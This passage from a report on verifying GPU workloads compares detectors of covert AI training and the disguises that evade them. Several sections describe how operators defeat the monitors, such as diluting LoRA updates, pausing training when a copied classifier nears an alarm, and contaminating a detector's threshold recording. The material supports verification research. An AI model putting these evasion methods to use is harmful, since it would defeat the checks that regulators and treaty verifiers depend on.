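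The random forest was 98.2 percent accurate at telling whether a 30-second window contained training. It flagged 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others. Its precision, the share of flagged windows that did contain training, was 97.4 percent. Accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows, at 98.15 percent. Logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, reached 89.8 percent, so a lot of the evidence lies in how the features combine.

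The detector's precision depends heavily on the share of windows that are training. The published rates imply that this share was slightly more than half in the test set. If it were one in a hundred, the same detector would correctly flag 99 out of 10,000 windows and wrongly flag about 303, so about three out of four alarms would be false.

The 98.2 percent covers both ordinary and disguised work. The corpus pools all nine GPU models, and 421 of its 867 training runs were deliberate attempts to disguise training, many of them variations on methods that also appeared in the fitting data. On undisguised work alone, the pooled classifier made no errors when it had examples of other runs from the same GPU models. Average accuracy was 97.6 percent when Rahman and Tajdari left out one undisguised workload at a time, so that the classifier had no examples of the program it was classifying. That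 figure is more useful for a verifier whose customers are honest but run unfamiliar programs.

The classifier worked surprisingly well on new GPU models. When fitted to eight models and tested on the ninth, it scored 100 percent in eight of the nine cases and more than 99 percent in the other, the B200. However, this test is easier than it sounds. The A100 and the H100 each appear in two versions, so leaving out one version still leaves a similar chip in the fitting data. Many of the programs also ran on several GPUs, so the classifier often had examples of the same program on another chip.

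The classifier worked much less well when fitted on a single GPU model. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent when it was fitted on one data-centre model and tested on another, but often fell below 50 percent, no better than guessing, when it went from a consumer card to a data-centre GPU.

Level features are a likely cause, though Rahman and Tajdari don't isolate it. If all the examples come from a laptop GPU with 6 gigabytes of memory, a tree might split on whether a program uses more than 4. On a B200, almost every AI program does, so the split no longer distinguishes between them. Power has the same problem, since an H100 drawing 70 watts is idle, while a laptop GPU drawing 70 watts may be working hard. Small cards also can't hold large models, so the classifier gets no examples of the work that data-centre GPUs mostly do. Fitting on many kinds of GPU helps because thresholds that suit only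 one kind become less useful, so the forest relies more on patterns that the GPUs share.

The failure of a single consumer card matters little to a regulator, because a regulator can collect examples from many GPUs. The gaps in the list of programs are more serious. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that the list leaves out inference for many users at once, which is the main work of a commercial chatbot service. It also leaves out routine data processing, and no run used more than eight GPUs. The false-alarm rate for a real inference data centre could therefore be quite different from 3 percent.

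### One current probe, ten million samples a second

Gargiulo and Kulp used a single source of far more detailed data. They recorded 930 five-second traces from the Rogowski coil on the supply cable of one H200. They ran seventeen open language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights each, on four tasks: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training with gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several batches before it updates the weights. They recorded each combination of model and task ten times, reloading the model each time, and also recorded each of 25 non-AI workloads ten times.

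For each model, inference and ordinary training used the same batch size and text length. This makes it harder for the classifier to tell the two apart by size alone. But it also makes the inference unusual, because the chip repeatedly processed whole batches of text, as in prefill, and never generated tokens. The corpus therefore contains no decode, the phase in which a chatbot usually spends most of its time.

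At 10 million samples a second, a five-second trace contains 50 million numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp reduce these to 30 features, 22 of which describe the spectrum, meaning how much of the variation in current occurs at each frequency. Fourteen of these 22 give the share of the variation in bands from 20 Hz to 8 MHz, and the rest summarise the spectrum's overall shape. The other eight features are based on the envelope, a curve showing how strongly the current fluctuates over time, averaged over two milliseconds. They include how regularly the envelope repeats and how much of the time it is quiet.

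None of the features depends on the absolute size of the signal, so doubling the current without changing its pattern gives the same 30 numbers. This should help a classifier transfer to a larger GPU, but Gargiulo and Kulp had only one card and couldn't test that.

Their random forest also works in two stages, first separating AI from non-AI work and then training from inference. On language models absent from its training data, it classified 97 percent of the traces correctly, with a macro-averaged F1 of 0.955. Labelling every trace as training would have been right for 55 percent of them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 300 new traces using the same general design and obtained a macro-averaged F1 of 0.933 on held-out groups. So the result doesn't depend on one set of recordings, although Kimpson used the same type of GPU from the same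 provider.

#### Why the optimizer update stands out

Unlike inference, training includes a backward pass and an optimizer update. The backward pass, like the forward pass, consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, so the two look fairly similar in the chip's current draw. The optimizer update mostly moves data, so it looks different.

With the Adam optimizer, the chip reads four numbers for each weight and writes three during an update. At two bytes per number, updating a model with 14 billion weights moves about 196 gigabytes. An H200 can move at most 4.8 terabytes a second, so by this rough estimate the update lasts at least 40 milliseconds. The arithmetic units spend most of that time waiting for data, and the fluctuations in current become much smaller. In the recordings, one gradient-accumulation cycle of a 14-billion-weight model took 1.24 seconds. Training therefore shows a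 brief drop in current fluctuations once per cycle, and inference has no equivalent.

LoRA leaves a much shorter gap because it updates far fewer weights. Gargiulo and Kulp could still recognise LoRA in ordinary fine-tuning, but it was the hardest case when they hid updates among inference.

#### Why the signal is slow

Frequencies above 20 kHz account for only about 0.4 percent of the variation in current during the forward pass, the backward pass and inference, and for 1.5 percent during the update. In Kimpson's recordings, 99.3 percent of the variation during training is likewise below 20 kHz. The phases of a training step differ most clearly below 200 Hz. This is consistent with Gargiulo and Kulp losing only two percentage points of accuracy when they thinned out their recordings.

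Part of the explanation is probably electrical. Voltage converters and capacitors sit between the cable and the processor. The capacitors store a little charge and supply it during very short bursts of demand, so the current in the cable rises only when the demand lasts longer. This smooths out brief changes in the chip's activity.

The timing of the work must also matter. One cycle at 20 kHz lasts 50 microseconds. A large matrix multiplication can easily take longer than that, a layer involves several such multiplications, and a full pass through the model can take hundreds of milliseconds. Training and inference differ in the order and length of these larger blocks, so a verifier doesn't need to follow the individual operations inside them.

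### What each detector misses

The two detectors use largely different evidence. NVML readings show whether a job's memory use is growing, and they can cover a minute or an hour without producing much data. But they can miss a 40-millisecond update because it falls between two readings or is averaged out. The coil can detect the update but gives no information about memory use or average power. It can still detect a slow rhythm indirectly, when the fast fluctuations regularly grow and shrink.

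Gargiulo and Kulp used short recordings and made sure that every training trace contained at least one complete update, partly by limiting how many batches a model processed before updating. A large training run may update less often. If its steps took 20 seconds, only about one in four five-second recordings would include an update, so a verifier would need longer recordings or many of them.

The non-AI examples also differ. Rahman and Tajdari mostly use complete applications, such as a rendering program or a simulation of moving particles. Gargiulo and Kulp mostly use single operations repeated in an endless loop, such as sorting, copying data or multiplying matrices. These loops show what each kind of operation looks like, but a real scientific program combines many operations and might resemble a training run more closely.

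The 98.2 and 97 percent figures are hard to compare because they come from different tests. The first is for sorting 30-second windows into two classes, with disguised training included, and the second is for sorting five-second traces of undisguised work into three. The figures don't show that either signal is better, and nobody has yet published a test of both signals on the same runs.

### How the test data change the score

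A classifier's score depends on how different the test recordings are from the ones used for fitting. The two studies kept out different things:

| What the fitting data left out | Study | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individual undisguised runs, on familiar GPU models | Rahman and Tajdari | 100% |
| One undisguised workload | Rahman and Tajdari | 97.6% on average |
| One of nine GPU models | Rahman and Tajdari | 100% for eight models, over 99% for the B200 |
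| All but one data-centre GPU model, tested on other data-centre models | Rahman and Tajdari | Above 90% |
| All but one consumer card, tested on data-centre GPUs | Rahman and Tajdari | Often below 50% |
| Some of the language models, on one H200 | Gargiulo and Kulp | 97%, with three classes |

A classifier fitted on data from enough kinds of GPU seems to make more errors on an unfamiliar program than on an unfamiliar chip. This is inconvenient for a verifier, because there are only a few dozen relevant GPU models, while customers write new programs every day.

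The table omits the easiest test, which is to set aside some of the windows at random. Neither study reports a score for this test, and it would mean little. Rahman and Tajdari's 30-second windows start every 15 seconds, so each one shares half its readings with the window before it and the other half with the window after it. If they had set aside a random fifth of the windows, about 96 percent of those would have shared readings with at least one window in the fitting data.

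Even windows that don't overlap can reveal which run they come from. Suppose a training job occupies exactly 17,412 megabytes of memory throughout, and no other job uses the same amount. A tree can then label its windows correctly from that number alone, without learning how training differs from inference. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes the same problem in recordings of brain activity, where each person's signal has a distinctive spectrum. Rahman and Tajdari's rule of never splitting a run avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp go further and keep all recordings of a language model together. With a random split, for each test recording, the fitting data would have contained on average seven of the nine other recordings of the same model doing the same task.

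This effect may account for some of Tang and colleagues' 93 percent. A job that uses several GPUs produces several series of readings, and their dataset averages about five series per job. They set aside a fifth of the series for testing but don't mention keeping series from the same job together.

It is unknown how much a random split would inflate the test score of a GPU classifier, but the effect can be very large in other fields. *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (2026) describes a random forest that predicts how long ships stay in port. The forest explained 82 percent of the variation when rows from the same port stay could appear in both the fitting and the test data, but only 20 percent when all rows from a stay were kept together.

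A verifier should also test the detector on workloads from a later period than those it was fitted on. Software for training and inference changes constantly, and a detector fitted this year will have to classify next year's programs. *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction* (2026) examined this problem in models that predict how long jobs will run on a shared computing grid. Scores were high when jobs were split at random, because the same users and applications appeared in both the fitting and test data. On jobs from a later period, even a carefully tuned model explained only 24 percent of the variation in running time. Predicting running time is harder than recognising training, so a detector's scores may not drop by the same amount, but the same cause would apply.

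The strictest test would combine all these differences by trying a classifier on a new program, on an unfamiliar GPU in someone else's data centre, months after the classifier was fitted. Neither study attempted this. Kimpson came closer by applying Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to recordings of a different model and different software. One of the classifiers labelled every window of ordinary prefill as training.

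## Testing the classifiers on disguised training

Most of the scores so far come from workloads that nobody was trying to hide. An operator who wants to train in secret can rewrite the training program so that the chip's readings resemble those of permitted work. Unlike forged telemetry, these readings are real measurements, but they make the chip appear to be doing something else. Rahman and Tajdari tested such disguises against NVML counters, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested them against the current probe. In both studies the same researchers designed the disguises and the detector, so the results depend on how well two small teams could defeat their own detectors.

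### Twenty families of disguise

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses, then refitted the classifier with examples of those disguises. The first disguises changed how busy the GPU appeared. Later ones reduced memory use, imitated other programs, hid training among inference, or spread the work over several GPUs. For the last round, they assumed a white-box operator, who knows the detector's internals and shapes the work around them. They ended up with 59 disguised programs, which they grouped into 20 families.

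| Disguise | Round | Detected by a classifier fitted to no disguises | Detected with this family held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying how busy the GPU is | 1 | 6% | 94% |
| Keeping the GPU lightly loaded | 1 | 11% | 59% |
| Disrupting the rhythm of training | 1 | 96% | 100% |
| Using very little memory | 2 | 18% | 98% |
| Alternating with other work | 2 | 34–36% | 100% |
| Lowering the clock speed | 2 | 36% | 98% |
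| Imitating scientific computing or mining | 2 | 18–27% | 99% |
| Randomising the load | 2 | 91% | 100% |
| Steering the load automatically | 2 | 0% | 80% |
| Presenting continual small updates as inference | 3 | 57% | 100% |
| Diluting training with inference | 3 | 52–60% | 87% |
| Combinations based on low memory use | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Updating the weights less often | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Combinations padded with idle time | 4 | 19–100% | 98% |
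| Four multi-GPU families | 4 | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| White-box, full fine-tuning | 5 | Not tested | 87% |
| White-box, LoRA | 5 | Not tested | 43% |

When the classifier had examples of a family, it detected other runs from that family 100 percent of the time. This is useful against an operator who copies a published disguise. With the tested family held out, average detection was 95.2 percent over the 18 families that weren't white-box, and 92.2 percent over all 20. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote this average as 98.2 percent, which is actually the accuracy over the whole corpus.)

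These averages give every family equal weight, but an operator would choose the disguise that works best. Five families stayed below 90 percent. Among those that required no knowledge of the detector, keeping the GPU lightly loaded worked best, escaping detection 41 percent of the time.

The held-out test is also easier than facing a completely new kind of disguise, because many of the families are related. When one way of diluting training is missing from the examples, others remain. A harder test is to run one round's classifier on the next round's disguises before refitting it. In the third round, when Rahman and Tajdari first mixed training into inference, the existing classifier detected only 48 to 57 percent of the disguised training. After they added new features and examples, the held-out rates for the same disguises were 87 to 100 percent. A verifier's classifier would predate any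 new kind of disguise, so the lower figures are probably closer to what the verifier should expect at first. A verifier that stores its recordings could recheck them with a later classifier.

Detection was much better with several GPUs, at least 99.6 percent in all four held-out families. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the NVLink traffic that training creates between GPUs. Their nine counters don't measure that traffic, so the classifier can only have detected its effects on other readings, such as pauses while the GPUs wait for data. This is encouraging because serious training needs many GPUs. But no test used more than eight, and the four families are close variants of each other and of the single-GPU disguises.

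Some disguises increased power use outside the GPU. On a desktop computer connected to a smart plug, several kept the main processor so busy that the machine, excluding the GPU, drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. NVML doesn't report this extra power, but a meter measuring the whole machine would.

Rahman and Tajdari didn't measure how much each disguise slowed training, though a rough minimum slowdown is sometimes obvious. For example, a GPU that trains only half the time needs at least twice as long. They also built every disguise with PyTorch, a standard AI programming framework. An operator who wrote custom GPU routines would have more control over the readings, and nobody has tested the classifier against such routines.

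### Four disguises and what they cost

Gargiulo and Kulp tested fewer disguises but measured their overhead. They recorded 680 disguised traces, ten for each combination of four disguises and seventeen language models. The first disguise split the optimizer update into small pieces and ran inference between them. The second, throttling, slowed the work down. The third, dilution, placed real training steps among decoy inference. The fourth combined dilution with LoRA, which has a much shorter optimizer update to hide.

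| Disguise | Training speed lost | Detected by a classifier fitted to no disguises | Detected by a classifier fitted to the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the optimizer update | 28–56% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 39–42% | 74–92% | 100% |
| Dilution | 48–56% | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 34–69% | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an extra detection rule | 34–69% | 90–100% | 98–100% |

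The speed losses cover four of the models and are relative to full fine-tuning of the same model. A run takes 1.4 times as long with a 28 percent loss and 3.3 times as long with a 69 percent loss. For diluted LoRA, this comparison understates the slowdown, because ordinary LoRA is usually much faster than full fine-tuning.

Diluted LoRA was hard to detect because the update filled only about 1 percent of each recording. The classifier's features summarise all five seconds, so a short event barely changes them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule to detect the update directly by searching each recording labelled as inference for a brief, deep drop in current fluctuations. If most of the remaining variation is at low frequencies, the rule changes the label to training. The low-frequency condition excludes moments when the GPU is idle, which have a different spectrum.

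The rule raised detection to at least 98 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp designed it after finding that the classifier missed diluted LoRA, so this result is weaker evidence than detecting an unfamiliar disguise would be. They set the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their undisguised recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points for one version of the detector and by 2.5 for another. Nobody has tested the rule against an operator who knows about it.

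Fitting a classifier to disguises can also make it raise more false alarms. Kimpson tried both of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings. The one fitted to disguises caught all three runs in which training shared the GPU with inference, but it also labelled all ordinary prefill as training. The one fitted only to undisguised work mislabelled 2.4 percent of the prefill and missed one of the three shared runs entirely. Kimpson used a much smaller model and a much lower sampling rate, so these figures don't show how the classifiers would perform under their original conditions. But a verifier can't assume that a classifier fitted to disguises will work elsewhere. One possible reason for the false alarms is that diluted training consists mostly of inference, so a classifier that has to label it as training may start to label inference alone as training too.

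### From short recordings to long runs

Both classifiers work from seconds or minutes of readings, while a large training run lasts for weeks. A month contains 86,400 windows of 30 seconds. With a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, honest work would trigger about 2,600 alarms a month. A verifier couldn't investigate each one and would have to look at the share of flagged windows instead.

Even the 43 percent detection rate for white-box LoRA looks useful over many windows. In an hour, the classifier would flag about 52 of 120 windows of disguised training, compared with about 4 of 120 windows of honest work. If errors occurred at random, the verifier could quickly tell the two apart.

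But the errors probably cluster by model. The range of 48 to 88 percent for diluted LoRA is a 95 percent confidence interval for the average over seventeen models. An interval that wide implies that the models differ about as much as they would if the detector caught nearly every recording of some and missed nearly every recording of others. An operator using one of the missed models could train for a month with little more chance of being caught than in the first minute. False alarms can cluster too, as Kimpson's prefill shows, so some honest customers might trigger alarms all day.

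### Does the backward pass give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to favour the verifier in the long run, because training on a token takes about three times as much energy as processing it in inference, however the operator disguises it. But a power meter doesn't count tokens. Suppose that processing one token in a forward pass takes an amount of energy e. If the chip processes M tokens for inference and trains on N tokens, the total energy for computation is

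E = e × (M + 3N).

The verifier can measure E, but many combinations of M and N give the same total. If the power reading fits 9,000 inference tokens a second, the operator could instead be training on 3,000 tokens a second and serving none, or serving 6,000 and training on 1,000. To tell these apart, the verifier would need an independent count of the tokens served.

The value of e is also uncertain because it depends on how many requests the chip handles at once. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* explains that the operator can also change the energy per operation through choices such as the number format. With LoRA, the factor of three falls to about two.

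The energy argument therefore shows that secret training uses up capacity, but not that the verifier will notice the training. An operator that still has to serve real customers can train only on the remaining capacity, so the run takes longer.

It also explains less of the experimental success than it seems to. In Rahman and Tajdari's two-stage classifier, the stage that separates training from inference uses patterns over time, not average power. No physical law prevents an operator from altering those patterns.

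### When the operator knows the detector

In the fifth round, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises with full knowledge of the fourth-round classifier. One approach timed the training so that no single window contained much of it. Another ran a copy of the classifier alongside the work and paused training whenever the copy came closer to flagging it. The best disguise evaded the classifier 94 percent of the time.

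Rahman and Tajdari call this a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. That description is reasonable for a domestic regulator or a cloud provider, which could keep its detector secret. It fits an agreement between rival states much less well. Neither side would accept a monitoring device that only the other understood, since it might leak secrets or produce false accusations. Both would insist on inspecting it, so under a treaty the operator would ordinarily have white-box knowledge of the classifier without stealing anything.

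The 43 and 87 percent detection rates come from a classifier that Rahman and Tajdari refitted after designing the white-box disguises. The disguises targeted the old version, and the operator never got to study the new one, so these rates describe a verifier that updates its detector in secret. When the operator knew the detector it faced, detection fell to as low as 6 percent. That figure would matter more under a treaty that made every update public, because the operator could adapt each time. Rahman and Tajdari say they don't know whether repeated rounds would make the classifier resistant to white-box disguises in general, or whether such an operator could always defeat it.

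One proposal is to publish the detector but keep the sampling times secret. The verifier would examine randomly chosen moments and change the schedule for each audit, so an operator could not pause training for an inspection or fit it around known window boundaries. This would do little against training that looks like inference all the time. A monitor that already examines every window gains nothing from random inspection times, though it could still vary where the windows begin.

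The other answer is to rely on physical signatures that are hard to imitate. The optimizer update is a good candidate, because training has to change the weights at some point and the chip has to move data to do it. An operator who knows that a detector looks for the update still can't leave it out, but can make it smaller, as LoRA already does, or less frequent. Gargiulo and Kulp's results show that the update is difficult to hide with the disguises they tried, but they don't establish a minimum overhead for every possible disguise.

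### Who would pay to hide

Scher and Thiergart were pessimistic about such methods in 2024, before either study appeared. They thought many looked easy to spoof, for example by slowing training by 20 percent so that it resembled inference, and that a state could tolerate the slowdown.

The experiments suggest that spoofing is harder than that. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent, and three of the four still failed almost completely against a classifier fitted to the others. However, these were early attempts by two researchers with one GPU, and they didn't optimise the disguises for speed. Scher and Thiergart had in mind a government with far more people and money, which could probably find disguises that slow training less.

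Disguised training may need more computation as well as more time. In small experiments reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that an extremely irregular schedule needed roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same result.

Whether the added cost deters anyone from disguising training depends on what the rule requires. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, estimate that training a frontier model costs around $100 million. If the cost rises in proportion to chip time, Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises would add about $39 million to $226 million. They would also stretch a three-month run to between four and ten months, during which competitors could release better models. A company that only has to report its training run would do better to report it, which is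 much cheaper than disguising it.

A ban is different, because the developer has no legal way to get the model. A government that considers the model vital to its security might accept a run that costs two or three times as much. So might a group planning to cause mass harm, which can wait if it has no competitors. A verifier would also need measures against them that don't depend on recognising the work, such as a register of chips and checks on where they are.

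The slowdown from disguising training also matters less for small jobs. Fine-tuning an existing model with LoRA might take a day, and few people would mind if it took three. Diluted LoRA was also the hardest disguise to detect in both studies. Training a large model from scratch normally means updating all its weights on many chips over a much longer period, which gives the verifier more evidence. The detectors therefore seem better suited to enforcing limits on large training runs than to stopping people from adapting existing models.

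### Splitting a run across providers

A tenant could also avoid a threshold by dividing a run among several cloud providers. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. The tenant might run the parts one after another, passing partly trained weights from one provider to the next, or run them at the same time and exchange updates between them. The tenant could combine either method with masking, which makes the work look like something other than training.

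They propose that providers pool their records. Each provider would verify its customers' identities and record how much computation each large job used, how fast it ran, and how much data moved between machines. A job that exceeds the limits on all these measures would count as training, and one that exceeds any of them would count as potential training. A central body would add up the computation in each customer's suspicious jobs, including parallel jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough, the body would inspect the customer. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a limit of 10^24 for single jobs, so that the records also include the smaller parts of a divided run.

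Seferis and Fist argue that masking can't defeat this system because it can only add activity. Fake internet traffic may make training look like inference, but it doesn't reduce the computation that training needs. This argument is right about total computation but weaker for speed, which an operator can reduce by throttling. They address this by setting the speed limit so low that training a frontier model below it would take at least three years. They expect the model would be out of date by then.

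That makes the system very cautious. About 1,070 H100s running at their peak rate can perform 10^26 operations in three years. Any customer with more chips than that would attract attention, whether it was training models or running a chatbot. Seferis and Fist accept this because they assume there are fewer than ten relevant providers and only a few customers large enough to inspect.

A classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's could reduce the number of inspections by clearing customers who are only running inference, but it would also introduce new errors. If providers recognised only 43 percent of a customer's disguised training, a run more than twice the legal threshold could appear to be below it in their pooled records.

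Seferis and Fist identify one case where their system would fail, when training runs in parallel parts that exchange almost no data. At the time, researchers had shown such training only for small models on a few servers. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that it is now feasible at much larger scales for about three times the cost of using a single cluster. Rahman recommends chip registers, whistleblower programmes and tighter registration rules for small clusters.

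## Checking a chip against its declared work

A classifier that looks for training can fail if an operator finds a disguise its designers didn't anticipate. A verifier could instead record what the permitted work looks like and flag everything that departs from it. Kimpson calls this a signature check. It needs no examples of training, but it needs a complete and genuine recording of the permitted work. The verifier normally has to make that recording on the operator's chips while the operator controls what runs on them.

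### Signatures of permitted work

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart proposed comparing a chip's activity with recorded signatures of approved workloads. Inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code, so they know what a chip is running while they measure its power, memory traffic or communication with other chips. They store the pattern as the signature of that workload, such as a particular Llama model answering requests on 128 H100s. After they leave, the monitoring equipment only has to check whether the chips stay close to an approved signature.

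A classifier the verifier builds on its own chips may not have been trained on examples of the operator's models, software or hardware. A signature avoids this problem because it comes from the chips the verifier will monitor. It should also be harder to imitate. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which training uses 40 percent of a chip's capacity on average and inference uses 20 percent. An operator could halve the speed of training to match the average for inference, but to pass a signature check it would have to reproduce the pattern of a specific inference service.

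The inspectors would still have access to secrets, though only for a limited time. The pattern probably depends little on what the text is about, so they could record it while the model answers harmless questions and would not need access when it handles sensitive ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the inspectors might have to live on site with restricted communication to their home country. Scher and Thiergart also expect a large share of AI chips to run a small number of inference workloads, which would keep the list of signatures short. But inspectors would need access again to record each new type of workload with its own pattern.

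Baker and colleagues describe a variant in which the verifier runs the declared work on its own similar hardware in a secure facility and records the signature. The operator can't slip training into a recording made this way. The verifier then counts how many hours the operator's chips were active and accepts only the hours that match an expected signature. However, the signature must carry over from the verifier's chips to the operator's. Baker and colleagues also warn that someone might have tampered with the verifier's hardware before delivery, and that an operator might condense a workload into fewer chip-hours while keeping its signature. A match therefore doesn't prove that the declared work took place, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* points out that a power meter can't confirm this by itself.

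### One GPU, 23.4 hours of current

Kimpson found no earlier experiment with a signature check based on sensors outside the chip. Kimpson's test used one H200 with a Rogowski coil on its supply cable. The setup resembles Gargiulo and Kulp's, but it took about 200,000 samples a second instead of 10 million. The recordings are also much longer, covering 23.4 hours in 62 runs, because a verifier would watch a GPU for hours and hidden training might start and stop at any time.

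All the AI work used a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work consisted of decode, prefill and idling. Kimpson also recorded ordinary training, non-AI programs and five disguises:

- time-sharing, in which the GPU alternates between training and inference
- co-location, in which training runs as a separate process beside the declared inference and uses the capacity that inference leaves free
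- irregular timing of the training steps
- padding
- a lower power limit

In the three versions of co-location, training took about 25, 50 or 75 percent of the GPU's time. In the 50 percent version, neither process paused, and the GPU's driver alone decided how they took turns. This unthrottled version was the most similar to declared work.

Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and reduced each to 25 features adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp. The detector is an isolation forest, which measures how easily a window can be separated from a collection of normal ones. To build one tree, the algorithm takes a random sample of the declared windows, picks a feature at random, and splits the windows at a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample. It splits each part again in the same way until every window is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth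 (*RIFT*, 2026).

To score a new window, the detector passes it through the same splits and counts how many it takes to reach the end of a branch. A typical window stays among similar ones for a long time, while an unusual one is soon alone. The standard score is

s = 2^(−h/c),

where h is the average number of splits over all trees (500 in this case) and c is the average for a random tree of the same size. With the default settings of Kimpson's software, c is about 10.2, so a window that takes about ten splits scores 0.5, and one that takes only five scores about 0.71. A higher score means that the window is less like the declared work.

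The verifier also has to set a threshold above which a score is too high. Kimpson set it using two separate recordings of declared work, one of decode and one of idling, each about 14 minutes long. The threshold is the score that 5 percent of the windows in these recordings exceed, which was 0.629, equivalent to about seven splits. The verifier's reference therefore consists of the fit set, from which the algorithm builds the trees, and the threshold set.

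For continuous monitoring, the detector scores a new five-second window every second. An alarm starts when it flags three of five consecutive windows and ends after five unflagged windows in a row, so a single odd window can't start or end an alarm by itself.

### Results with a complete reference

The detector flagged every window of co-located training and at least 99.9 percent of the windows in each of the other four disguise groups, although its reference contained no training. In data from a separate test day, it flagged 0.6 percent of declared decode windows and 0.1 percent of declared idle windows.

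On the same test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, inside declared inference by time-sharing. Four were cut off by the end of a recording, and the monitor caught the other 188. The median delay from the first training step to the alarm was 3.0 seconds. That is shorter than a window because the windows overlap and a window can score high with only a few seconds of training in it. The median excludes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on, presumably from the previous episode. Kimpson counted these as caught.

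The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The remaining 0.475 hours were decode. The monitor raised no alarms in that time, but with so little data, the true false-alarm rate during decode could still be as high as about six an hour.

The monitor still caught all 188 episodes when Kimpson changed the 5 percent in the threshold rule to anything from 1 to 10 percent, or changed the required share of flagged windows to anything from two in three to five in five.

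Even so, the margin was small. The lowest-scoring window of the unthrottled run scored 0.658. Kimpson estimated how much the threshold might vary by repeatedly resampling the two threshold recordings, which gave a range of 0.545 to 0.641. Hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. One likely reason is that an isolation forest only splits within the range of values in its reference. A value far outside that range therefore has the same effect as one just outside it, so very different kinds of undeclared work get similar scores.

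### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson then degraded the reference in several ways. Some of the changes could happen by accident, while others imitate an operator sabotaging the recording.

Suppose the operator honestly declares decode, prefill and idling, but the inspectors record only decode. With only decode as its reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the GPU's idle time. When the reference left out only prefill, the detector flagged every prefill window. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless during such a failure, but the verifier can tell that something is wrong and make the missing recording.

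A small change to the same reference made the monitor fail silently. Kimpson still fitted the detector only to decode but put idling back into the threshold set. Idling scored high because the detector had not been fitted to it. The threshold was the score that 5 percent of the set exceeded, and idling made up half the set, so the threshold rose from 0.569 to 0.786, above the score of every window of co-located training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on decode or idling. It also stopped flagging prefill, so there was no longer any sign that prefill was still missing from the reference.

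This can happen without cheating, for example if inspectors record the two parts on different days and the GPU is idle on only one of those days.

An operator could get a similar result deliberately by training while the inspectors record the threshold set. The threshold is the score that 5 percent of the windows exceed, so once training makes up about 5 percent of the set, the threshold falls among the training scores. Kimpson added 18 windows of ordinary training to the 340 in the set, which is 90 seconds in a recording of less than half an hour, and the detector no longer flagged any of the unthrottled run. A stricter threshold, the score that 10 percent of the windows exceed, gives little more protection, since 38 windows of training were enough to defeat it.

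Training in the fit works differently. The trees then contain similar windows, so it takes more splits to isolate training and its score falls. When 50 windows of training made up 7 percent of the fit, the detector flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run, but still flagged all of a LoRA run. The unthrottled run was harder to hide this way, and detection fell to zero only when training made up 60 percent of the fit. An operator would therefore need to contaminate the fit with something close to the work it later wants to hide. (Kimpson tested the contaminated references on individual runs, not on the 188 episodes.)

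### Testing a monitor that stays quiet

In the silent failures, the monitor raised no more alarms on declared work than a functioning monitor would. A verifier who sees no alarms for a month can't tell whether the operator has complied or the alarm threshold is too high. More months without alarms don't help, because they would be expected in either case.

The verifier can learn more with a positive control, in which it runs work it knows to be training and checks that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's ordinary training. The monitor whose threshold was set using only idling data flagged 0.17 percent, so a single test run would have exposed the failure.

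The same control would not have exposed the 90 seconds of training in the threshold set. Ordinary training scores higher than the unthrottled run, so a threshold can rise far enough to miss the unthrottled run while more than 99 percent of ordinary training still scores above it. The monitor would then pass the test despite missing the hidden work. When full fine-tuning had contaminated the fit, using full fine-tuning as the control would have exposed the fault, but using LoRA would not.

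| Fault in the reference | Hidden training | Alarms on declared work | Would a control run expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 188 episodes caught | One in 8.8 hours | No fault to expose |
| Prefill and idling missing from both parts | All co-located windows flagged | Almost constant while idle | Not needed, because the alarms already show it |
| Idling in the threshold set but not in the fit | All 188 episodes missed | None | Yes, with ordinary training |
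| Ordinary training as 5% of the threshold set | Unthrottled run missed completely | None | Not with ordinary training |
| Training as 7% of the fit | Full fine-tuning missed completely | None | Yes with full fine-tuning, no with LoRA |

A useful control therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training would. Of the programs Kimpson tried, the best choice would be training beside declared inference with neither process pausing, but an operator might find a disguise that resembles the declared work even more closely. With the signature check, the verifier doesn't have to anticipate disguises to build the detector, but still has to anticipate them to test it.

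### What warhead inspectors do

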